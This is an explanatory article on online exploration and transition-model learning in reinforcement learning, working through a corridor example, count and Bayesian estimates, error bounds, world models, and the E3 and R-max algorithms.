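# Online exploration and model learning when transition probabilities are unknown

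## The problem of acting in a world whose dynamics are unknown

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, a program or robot that chooses actions, can learn to choose better ones by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and observes the state that follows. Sometimes a designer can give the agent a complete description of how the environment responds, such as the rules of chess for a chess program. Often no such description is available, and the agent must find out what its actions do by taking them, as when a robot crosses unfamiliar ground or a program plays a game without being given the rules.

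When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has two tasks to do at the same time. In model learning, it uses recorded experience to estimate how the environment responds to its actions. In online exploration, it chooses which experience to collect next while still interacting with the environment. The tasks depend on each other, because a poor model misdirects exploration, and poor exploration leaves the model without data about places the agent may later need to cross.

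### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

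In one example, an agent moves along a corridor with a start room and ten more rooms, numbered 1 to 10. A lamp in the start room shows red or green, so that room counts as two states, start-red and start-green, and the corridor has twelve states in total. The agent has two actions. Forward moves it to the next room, or leaves it in place if it is in room 10. Back returns it to the start from anywhere, and the lamp then shows red or green with equal probability. The table of transition probabilities has 24 rows, one for each pair of state and action. Each of the twelve Forward rows has one certain outcome, and all twelve Back rows give each start state a probability of 1/2.

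The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it takes Forward in room 10 and nothing otherwise, and that $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent always goes Forward, room 10 has value $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, room 9 has value 9, and the start, ten moves away, has value $0.9^{10}\times 10\approx 3.49$.

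The step from room 10 to room 9 in that sum is an instance of the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its successors. For the best possible policy it reads:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

For a fixed policy $\pi$, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. An agent that knows $P$ and $r$ can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as its new guess, and repeats. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so with $\gamma=0.9$ about 22 passes cut it tenfold. This computation is called planning, and it requires no interaction with the environment.

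The equation contains the transition probabilities $P$, so an agent that doesn't know them cannot complete a single pass. The best it can do is substitute an estimate, called its transition model. Chen and colleagues assume the reward function is known and treat $P$ as the main unknown, a simplification that they say changes little in the statistics of the problem.

### Why random actions are not enough

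The simplest way to gather data is to act at random. In the corridor this goes badly. Let $E_k$ be the average number of steps that an agent choosing Forward and Back at even odds needs to get from the start to room $k$. It must first reach room $k-1$, which takes $E_{k-1}$ steps on average, and then take one more action. Half the time that action is Back, and the whole journey begins again. So

$$E_k=E_{k-1}+1+\tfrac12 E_k,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_k=2E_{k-1}+2 .$$

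With $E_0=0$, the sequence is 2, 6, 14, 30, and in general $E_k=2^{k+1}-2$. Reaching room 10 therefore takes 2,046 steps on average, although ten correctly chosen moves are enough.

Ten steps is a slightly unfair benchmark because it assumes an agent that already knows the layout. A fairer comparison is an agent that doesn't know what either action does in a new room but remembers what it has tried. The two lamp colours count as one start here. In a new room, the agent picks an action at random. If the pick was wrong, it walks back along the known route and takes the other action. A wrong pick in room $i$ adds $i+1$ steps and happens half the time, so the journey takes 37.5 steps on average. With twenty rooms, the same agent needs 125 steps on average, and the random agent needs about 2.1 million.

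Chains of this kind are a standard test of exploration methods. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calls them keylocks. In every state, one action leads forward and all the others lead back to the start. He cites a theorem that a learner mixing random actions into otherwise greedy behaviour can need exploratory steps exponential in the number of states. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) makes a similar calculation for a grid with a chest at the far end of a diagonal of length $N$. Random actions take $2^N$ episodes on average to reach the chest, compared with $(N+1)/2$ for an agent that repeats every move it has found to work.

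In these worst cases, random exploration is impractical because one wrong action undoes a long run of right ones. If Back moved the agent only one room back, random actions would reach room 10 in 110 steps on average. Random exploration is tolerable when mistakes are this easy to undo.

### The loop of acting and learning

An agent that explores deliberately repeats a cycle in which it acts, records what happened, updates its model, scores what the model still leaves unknown, and plans again. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) describes a version of this cycle that many later systems resemble. The agent stores each transition (the state, action and next state) in a dataset and trains several models on it. It then scores every state and action by how much the models' predictions disagree, and uses this score in place of the reward. This defines an imaginary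 MDP that starts from the agent's current state and gives the highest return for visiting states and actions where the models disagree. The agent solves this MDP by ordinary planning, takes the first action in the real environment, and repeats the cycle. Retraining and replanning at every step takes a lot of computation, so in practice both can run at fixed intervals.

Without the scoring step, which a newcomer might leave out, the agent would estimate the model from all data so far, compute the best policy for that model, and use the policy to gather more data. Chen and colleagues describe this scheme and point out that it optimises only for what the data already show, so regions with little data stay that way, however rewarding they might turn out to be. In the corridor, an agent that had found a small reward at the start and had never got past room 3 could go on collecting that reward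 for ever, even though its model was accurate everywhere it went.

Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* examines how much a learned model helps exploration in worlds without randomness. It compares Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly and keeps no map, with a variant that explores the same untried actions in the same order but uses a map to take the shortest known path to each. The variant never needs more steps than plain Q-learning. In one family of worlds with $n$ states, it needs at most on the order of $n^2$ steps, while plain Q-learning can need on the order of $n^3$. In another family, every method can need on the order of $n^3$ steps, because an agent can plan only through the part of the world it has already seen. Using a map also requires more computation between actions.

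A model can also supply simulated experience through rollouts, which are sequences of steps inside the model. Latyshev and Panov (2023) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that rollouts can train a policy, but only transitions from the real environment can train the model.

### What the agent may ask of its environment

How hard exploration is depends a good deal on the kind of access the agent has to its environment. The hardest case is a single continuous run in which the agent cannot reset to a starting state. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) treats this case as the standard one. In the corridor, Back works as a reset, but many environments have no such action.

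Current theory more often studies learning in episodes, where the agent runs a policy for a fixed number of steps and the environment then returns it to a starting state. Resets help an agent that would otherwise get stuck, but they can also interrupt it before it reaches a distant state. With episodes of ten steps, a random agent reaches room 10 only if all ten actions are Forward, which happens once in 1,024 episodes, or 10,240 steps, on average.

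Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, list several stronger forms of access. With a local simulator, the agent can return to any state it has already encountered and continue from there. Even random actions then work well in the corridor, because the agent can always resume from the furthest room it has reached. It needs two attempts per room on average and arrives after 20. With a generative model, also known as a global simulator, the agent can name any state and action and receive a sample of what follows. It can cover the whole corridor once with 24 queries, although a single query gives little information about the odds of the lamp. Chen and colleagues note that a generative model removes the need for exploration. An online agent, by contrast, starts without knowing which states it can reach or how to reach them.

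Local access has had practical successes. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) cites Go-Explore, a 2019 program that returned to earlier states of Atari games and obtained the best results of its time on several that were hard to explore. But the agent must still choose which states to return to, and *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes choosing informative states as perhaps the greatest difficulty in using such simulators. The corridor's hundredfold saving is also not typical of large problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that finding the best policy in a given class when the state space is large, without further assumptions, takes an intractable number of samples even with a local simulator. A physical robot usually has no such simulator, and exploration becomes a problem in its own right in the online case, whether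 continuous or in episodes.

### Uncertainty that data can remove

Most of the measures that agents use to score what they do not know come from three quantities in information theory. The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ is its average surprise, $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. The lamp after Back has an entropy of 1 bit.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$, and is zero only when the two are equal. If a model gives red a probability of 3/4 when the true probability is 1/2, the divergence is about 0.21 bits.

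Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces the entropy of $Y$. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two models of the action Forward in room 4. In one, Forward leads to room 5, and in the other it leaves the agent in place. The entropy of the next state is then 1 bit. It would be 0 if the agent knew the correct model, so the mutual information between model and next state is 1 bit, and the agent can identify the correct model by trying Forward once.

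For an agent that has already learned the lamp's odds, the lamp's next colour also has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the correct model does not reduce it, so the mutual information is zero. The two situations are equally unpredictable, but only the one in room 4 is worth visiting. The uncertainty in room 4 is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance of the environment and more data would remove it, while the lamp's is aleatoric, or randomness that remains however much data the agent collects.

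An agent can mistake randomness for something it has yet to learn, with harmful results. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) ran a small agent with a table of transition counts through a grid world with lava and slippery ice. Its score for what remained to be learned stayed high on the ice, where moves had random outcomes and further experience could not help. The agent discovered more of the world than the other agents did, but it kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava.

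Whether more data helps an agent also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example is a coin flip at one location, while the question concerns a second location where the answer is a fixed but hidden bit. The mutual information stays at one bit however many examples arrive from the first location, but a single observation at the second reduces it to zero. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that only ever presses Back at the start can measure the lamp to any precision and learn nothing about room 10. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from the kind that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The second kind matters most for exploration, because exploring consists of choosing where the data come from.

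The boundary with aleatoric uncertainty also shifts. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a model with more hidden variables may explain what another model treats as noise. If a concealed timer set the lamp, a model that included the timer could predict colours that the twelve-state model has to treat as chance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. For an exploring agent with a fixed set of states, the natural resource is any transition it can reach, and the usual distinction then works well enough.

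### Where the idea came from

The proposal to reward an agent for improving its model dates from the start of the 1990s. In an early design, which Schmidhuber dates to 1990, a controller received reward whenever its world model, a network that predicted the next input, made an error. Where the environment is random, such a controller seeks out the noise, because the errors there never stop. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore changed the reward to

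$$r(t)=r_{\text{ext}}(t)+\Delta o_C(t),$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is any reward that comes from outside and $\Delta o_C$ is the change in the estimated reliability of the model's predictions. The test was a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, since the controller soon concentrated on states where its predictions could still improve. This was one artificial world and a best-case figure, and random search is a weak opponent.

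The two terms of that sum are still the basic division in the field. The first is a reward for a task. The second is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. The name comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Latyshev and Panov observe that when the two are simply added, the agent no longer solves quite the task it was set. The alternative is to keep two policies, one that explores for intrinsic reward alone and one that performs the task. Shyam and colleagues also separate the two in time. Their agent first explores without a task, then uses the finished model for whatever tasks come up.

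## Estimating transition probabilities and measuring the estimate's error

An agent plans with an estimate of the transition probabilities, whether it explores for an intrinsic reward or for a task. The form of that estimate depends on the environment. A table of counts is enough for the corridor, where the agent can tell all twelve states apart. A walking robot almost never meets exactly the same joint angles twice, so its model must generalise between nearby states. An agent that receives only camera images must also work out what the states are.

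### Counts and Dirichlet posteriors

Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of those occasions on which it arrived in $s'$. The count estimate is the observed frequency:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

The agent uses recorded transitions to estimate one probability distribution for each row of the table. The estimates are observed frequencies, and the agent can judge their reliability only from the number of visits. If it presses Back once and sees red, its estimate for red is 1. After a thousand presses, the estimate may be 0.5, which is more reliable because it is based on more visits.

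A Bayesian agent builds the uncertainty into the estimate. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all the forms a row could take. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at a row $(p_1,\dots,p_S)$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i-1}$. The probability of the observed data is $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$, so multiplying the two gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_i+n_i$. Each update therefore adds one to a counter. If every $\alpha_i$ equals $\alpha$, the posterior mean is

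$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')+\alpha}{n(s,a)+S\alpha}$$

In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) set $\alpha=1$ for worlds in which any state can follow any other, which amounts to adding one fictitious observation of each successor. For mazes, where most moves have a nearly certain outcome, they set $\alpha=0.25$ and told the agent which successors were possible.

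The choice of prior matters when data are scarce. Suppose the agent has pressed Back ten times and seen red six times and green four times. With $\alpha=1$ and all twelve states allowed, the posterior mean for red is $7/22$, or 0.32, and the ten rooms that Back never leads to have a combined probability of 0.45. If the agent knows that only the two lamp states can follow, the mean for red is $7/12$, or 0.58. The posterior's standard deviation, which measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the lamp, is then 0.14, and it falls to 0.016 after 500 reds and 500 greens.

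### How many visits a row needs

Agents that use plain counts need a separate statement of how wrong the frequencies may be. The usual measure is the L1 distance, $\|\hat p-p\|_1=\sum_i|\hat p_i-p_i|$, which runs from 0 to 2. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates the standard bound, which Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For $S$ possible next states and $n$ independent samples,

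$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

The factor $2^S-2$ comes from counting sets of next states. If the L1 distance is at least $\epsilon$, then some set of states, such as the set of all overestimated states, has an observed frequency at least $\epsilon/2$ above its true probability. For any fixed set, each sample independently falls in it or does not, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such an excess to $e^{-2n(\epsilon/2)^2}=e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. The observed frequencies of the empty set and the full set always equal their true probabilities, so summing over the other $2^S-2$ sets gives the bound $(2^S-2)e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$.

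Solving for $n$ with failure probability $\delta$ gives

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}$$

The corridor has $S=12$ states. For an L1 error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, one state-action pair needs $200\ln(4094/0.05)$, or about 2,263 visits. The bound must usually hold for every pair at once. To ensure this, *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) divides the permitted failure probability among the pairs, which raises the requirement for the corridor's 24 pairs to about 2,900 visits each. An agent with a generative model could collect these in about 70,000 queries. An online agent needs about 197,000 steps, because it must walk to a distant room each time it tests Back there.

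The logarithm turns $2^S$ into a term proportional to $S$, so the number of visits needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 1,000 states, each pair needs about 139,000 visits. If the agent knows that only two next states can follow a pair, $S$ becomes 2 and that pair needs only about 740 visits. *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics* (2026) does this for communication channels, counting only the next states that can occur. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) shows that with two next states the bound is the same as Hoeffding's bound for a coin.

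These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and the corridor is much easier. Every Forward row has one certain outcome, so the count estimate is exact after one visit, although the agent cannot know it is exact. The lamp needs about 385 visits by a normal approximation, roughly half of 740.

The bound also assumes independent samples. Repeated outcomes of one state-action pair behave this way in a true MDP, but they may not if the agent's states omit relevant history. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) uses a martingale argument that holds under such dependence. Its bound is far weaker, requiring about 178,000 visits for twelve outcomes and the same error and failure probability.

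### Gaussian processes and neural ensembles

Many physical systems have states that are lists of real numbers. In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) write such a system as $x_{k+1}=f^*(x_k,u_k)+w_k$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input (the action), $f^*$ an unknown function and $w$ Gaussian noise. Learning the transition model then means learning $f^*$.

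A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. The designer chooses a kernel $k(z,z')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, where an input $z$ combines a state and an action. The covariance is usually high for neighbouring inputs, so an observation at one is informative about the other. From the recorded inputs and outputs $y$, the process gives a mean and a variance at any new input:

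$$\mu(z)=k_z^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_z^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_z$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances among the recorded inputs, $k_z$ contains the covariances between them and the new input, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Because the noise has its own parameter, $\sigma_n$ measures only epistemic uncertainty. For example, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation, the standard deviation $\sigma_n$ falls from 1 to 0.44 at an input that has a correlation of 0.9 with the observed one. It stays at 1 at an uncorrelated input. The exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, so it is practical only for fairly small datasets.

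Neural networks can use much more data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ensemble, in which several networks receive the same state and action, and each outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The networks start from different random weights and usually process the data in different orders, but they tend to agree where data are plentiful. The average of their variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their means, called the ensemble disagreement, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

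Both estimates depend on details of the training. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of RWM-U, a model of a four-legged robot with an ensemble of five. A standard Gaussian likelihood rewards a network for matching its predicted variance to its actual errors. The RWM-U code instead penalised the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution. For a predicted mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and true outcome $y$, the expected penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. The predicted noise shrank towards zero during training, and RWM-U's developers had taken the low figure as a sign that the environment contained little randomness. The five members also shared 89% of their parameters, so they could disagree only about information that the shared part of the network passed on to them.

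### World models that learn their own states

When observations are images, the model has to construct a state from them before it can predict the next state. For example, Mantiuk and colleagues ran a second grid-world agent that received only partial images instead of its position and heading. This agent used DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which is still a common reference point.

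DreamerV3 learns from sequences of images, actions, rewards and flags that mark the end of an episode. An encoder turns each image into a code $z_t$ made of discrete variables. A recurrent network computes a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, code and action. The transition model is a dynamics predictor that uses $h_t$ alone to give a probability distribution over $z_t$ before the new image arrives. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

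The training loss combines the errors of those reconstructions and predictions with the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the dynamics predictor's. The divergence appears in the loss twice, with a weight of 1 to improve the predictor and 0.1 to make the codes easier to predict. Because a code that contained no information would be the easiest to predict, both terms stop having an effect once the divergence falls below about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every set of code probabilities. Like the fictitious counts of a Dirichlet prior, this keeps every probability above zero. A probability of zero could make the divergence infinite.

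The predictor's distribution shows how varied the next code may be, but does not separate randomness from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. To estimate the epistemic uncertainty, researchers add an ensemble of predictors for the next code. Berger and colleagues used five.

### Measures of accuracy

Little and Sommer score a learned table by its missing information, which is the KL divergence from the true row to the estimated row, summed over all state-action pairs. An agent that begins in the corridor with a uniform estimate over twelve states is missing 3.58 bits for each Forward row and 2.58 bits for each Back row, about 74 bits in all. Count estimates do badly on this measure early on, because if the first press of Back shows red, the estimated probability of green is zero and the missing information is infinite.

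The Dirichlet posterior mean avoids this, and Little and Sommer prove that it minimizes the expected divergence from the truth for an agent whose prior is correct. The divergence of an estimate $q$ from the truth $p$ is $\sum p\log p-\sum p\log q$, and only the second term depends on $q$. Averaging over the posterior replaces $p$ in that term with its posterior mean, so by Gibbs' inequality the expected divergence is smallest when $q$ equals that mean.

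Total variation is half the L1 distance, or the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. A model that assigns probability 3/4 to one outcome of a fair lamp has a total variation of 0.25. Pinsker's inequality says that the L1 distance is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot D}$, where $D$ is the divergence in bits. For the lamp, this bound is 0.54, close to the actual distance of 0.5. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) uses the same inequality to derive tighter L1 bounds from bounds on the divergence. The L1 distance does not bound the divergence in general, because the divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a possible outcome, however rare.

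Both measures require the true probabilities, which only the designer of a test environment has. An agent without them can compute held-out prediction error, its average error on recorded transitions that it did not use for training. These transitions come from states the agent has visited, so a low error is no evidence about the rest of the environment.

Users of the model often care most about the error in planned value, meaning the gap between what a policy earns in the model and what it earns in reality. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats accuracy of prediction and usefulness for decisions as separate properties. (Whether an agent should aim for accuracy everywhere or only where a task needs it is a question of cost.)

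### From model error to value error

The simulation lemma, which first appeared in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, turns an error in transition probabilities into an error in value. Fix a policy, and suppose that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Let $V$ be the policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value in the model, and let $P_s$ and $\hat P_s$ be the true and estimated distributions of the state after $s$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

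$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s')\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P_s(s')-\hat P_s(s')\big]\hat V(s')$$

Call the largest value error in any state $\Delta$. The first sum is an average of value errors, so it is at most $\Delta$. In the second, an L1 error of $\epsilon$ means that a probability of at most $\epsilon/2$ is in the wrong place, and moving it can change the value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ per unit, the largest value any state can have. Therefore

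$$\Delta\le\gamma\Delta+\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the limit is 4.5, while the largest possible value is 10. The guarantee may therefore be of little use even when the model misplaces only 5% of the probability at each step. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single wrong transition can eliminate all later reward, and the other because the error can recur at every step.

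The true worst case is somewhat better. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma adds a fresh error at every step, even after the accumulated errors exceed all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon/2$ of it, so with $\epsilon=0.1$ at least 60% remains after ten steps. For known rewards this leads to

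$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)}$$

which is about 3.1 in the example. No smaller bound is possible. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it, in which one state pays 1 for ever while the model predicts a small chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing. In the corridor, suppose the model wrongly gives Forward in room 10 a 5% chance of returning to the start. The value error there is only 2.3, because the agent can walk back. The gap between the two bounds widens as the discount factor approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, where values cannot exceed 100, the lemma permits an error of 495 and the tight bound one of 83.

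An agent that plans in its model and then acts in reality can lose up to twice the value error, since the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent selects. This guarantee requires an error limit that holds for every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for models that are accurate only on average over the collected data. It adds a second term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the policy that collected the data, so a low average error is weak evidence that the model is accurate for a policy that leads to new states.

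### How errors grow over a rollout

In a rollout the model's prediction becomes its next input, and each prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument for continuous states. Suppose that every one-step prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and that the model stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $L$. If the error after $k$ steps is $e_k$, the next error is at most $Le_k+\epsilon$, and after $K$ steps

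$$e_K\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1})$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the outcomes by the size of $L$. With a one-step error of 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for $L=0.9$, 0.5 for $L=1$ and 11.6 for $L=1.1$. Small errors fade in a system that settles on its own and grow in one that amplifies disturbances, such as a pole balanced upright.

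Measured prediction error often grows quickly over a rollout. In the driving model of *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), the average error in predicted reward rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions through several latent models. One model, based on the LeWorldModel (LeWM) design, began to deviate substantially at step 50 in several of the six clips. By step 100, its images were badly corrupted in all three clips from one set of long tasks. A different training scheme reduced these errors.

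Training a model on its own predictions can reduce the error that builds up over many steps. Singh compared two versions of the four-legged robot's model, one trained on single steps from real states and the other on its own rollouts. At 368 steps, a little over seven seconds of motion, the single-step version had 5.9 times the error of the rollout version and was worse on all ten held-out episodes. The single-step version was slightly better at predicting one step on short stretches of data. What a model predicts can also matter. *SkyJEPA* (2026) found that errors compounded less on quadrotors, small four-rotor aircraft, when a model predicted a learned code instead of the physical state.

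One-step accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three trained versions of LeWM whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant goals. The versions also differed in how much history they received, so accuracy may not have caused these results.

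A high reward does not prove that a model is accurate either. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared predicted codes with the codes the same model computed from what really happened, on a scale where 100% is perfect. On CartPole, a simulated cart that must swing up a pole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30 when it received the exact physical state. TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6% after 10 steps when it worked from images, but it still solved the task. Its learned policy and value networks made up for the poor dynamics, and its reward fell sharply when it planned with the dynamics alone.

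### Whether the stated uncertainty can be trusted

An agent can live with an inaccurate model if it knows where the errors are. Sukhija and colleagues define a well-calibrated model as one for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_n(z)-f^*(z)|\le\beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_n(z)$$

for every input, every component of the state and every stage $n$ of learning, where $\beta_n$ is a known multiplier. Gaussian processes satisfy this for a wide class of functions when the kernel suits the system. Neural networks usually need a correction after training.

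Singh's tests of RWM-U show how large the correction can be. Disagreement among the five networks ranked the errors in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it greatly underestimated their size. About 68% of errors should fall within one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% did at 100 steps. This was partly because all five networks received their average prediction as the next input, so their spread at step 100 reflected disagreement about that one step and none of the earlier drift. Letting each network follow its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. An agent could use such a measure uncorrected to choose the less familiar of two places, but not to decide how far to trust a rollout.

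In latent models, disagreement between predictors can fail even to rank predictions by their error. Berger and colleagues ran Dreamer-type models for 50 steps on four simulated control tasks and executed the same actions in the simulator itself. The models' error grew throughout, while disagreement stayed low or, when the rollout began in an unfamiliar state, quickly fell to the level of familiar states. The rollouts appeared to drift back towards latent codes that were common in the training data, where the predictors agree, regardless of what the simulated body was doing. The predicted rewards were also consistently too high, so a planner would have overestimated the reward of its plans while disagreement was low.

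Rescaling the predicted uncertainty on fresh data helps within limits. RWM-U needed a factor of 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps, so no single factor works at every horizon. With a separate factor for each horizon, Singh restored 68% coverage within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, not the target 95%. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates on whole trajectories because successive states in a trajectory are too closely related to count as separate evidence. Its guarantee requires the calibration trajectories and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. An exploring agent breaks this condition whenever it deliberately goes somewhere its earlier trajectories did not.

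## Optimism about untried actions and posterior sampling

An ordinary planner treats a transition estimate based on one visit like an estimate based on a thousand, even though a table of visit counts shows where the model is weak. An agent can correct this with optimism, planning as if the uncertain parts of the environment were as favourable as the data allow. It can also use posterior sampling, drawing one model at random from its posterior and planning as if that model were true. Both approaches lead the agent to visit places it knows little about, and both have guarantees in environments small enough to tabulate.

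### Known and unknown states in E3

Kearns and Singh gave the first such guarantee for general MDPs with the algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). In a state it has rarely visited, an E3 agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in the state often enough to estimate their outcomes reliably, it treats the state as known. The agent's model covers only the known states, and every transition that leaves them goes to a single extra state with no exit.

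The agent makes two plans with this model. In the exploitation plan the extra state pays nothing, so the agent collects what reward it can among the known states. In the exploration plan only the extra state pays, so the agent heads out of the known states as fast as possible. It follows the exploitation plan if that plan earns close to the optimal return, and otherwise explores. (Kearns and Singh first assume that the agent knows the optimal return, and later remove the assumption.)

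One of the two plans always works. Suppose no plan confined to the known states comes within $\alpha$ of the optimal return over the next $T$ steps. Then the optimal policy earns at least $\alpha$, on average, from paths that leave the known states. If no path can earn more than $G$, the optimal policy leaves with probability at least $\alpha/G$, and the exploration plan leaves with at least that probability. Each departure adds data about one of finitely many unknown states, so exploration eventually ends.

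### R-max, step by step

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with one. Their algorithm, which takes its name from the maximum reward, works as follows in an MDP:

1. The agent marks every state-action pair as unknown. In its model, each unknown pair leads with certainty to a fictitious state that pays the maximum reward at every step for ever.
2. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it, recording each reward and next state.
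3. When a pair reaches a threshold of $m$ visits, the agent marks it as known and replaces its row in the model with the observed frequencies.
4. The agent plans again with the new model and returns to step 2.

In the corridor, with a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, every unknown pair has a value of 10 in the model. Suppose the threshold is 20 visits, Forward in room 10 gives a reward of 1 as before, and the agent breaks ties in favor of unknown pairs. The agent then tries any unknown action in its current room. When both actions there are known, it walks to the nearest room with an unknown action.

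The agent spends most of its steps testing Back. Each test in room $k$ takes $k$ steps to walk there and one to press Back, so 20 tests in each of the ten numbered rooms take $20\times(2+3+\dots+11)=1{,}300$ steps. Testing Back in the two start states adds 40, and testing Forward in room 10, where it leaves the agent in place, adds 20. The agent makes all its other tests of Forward while walking to the rooms. It therefore knows the whole table after about 1,360 steps, or slightly more if one lamp colour comes up too rarely. An agent acting at random would need about 41,000 steps on average just to press Back in room 10 twenty times.

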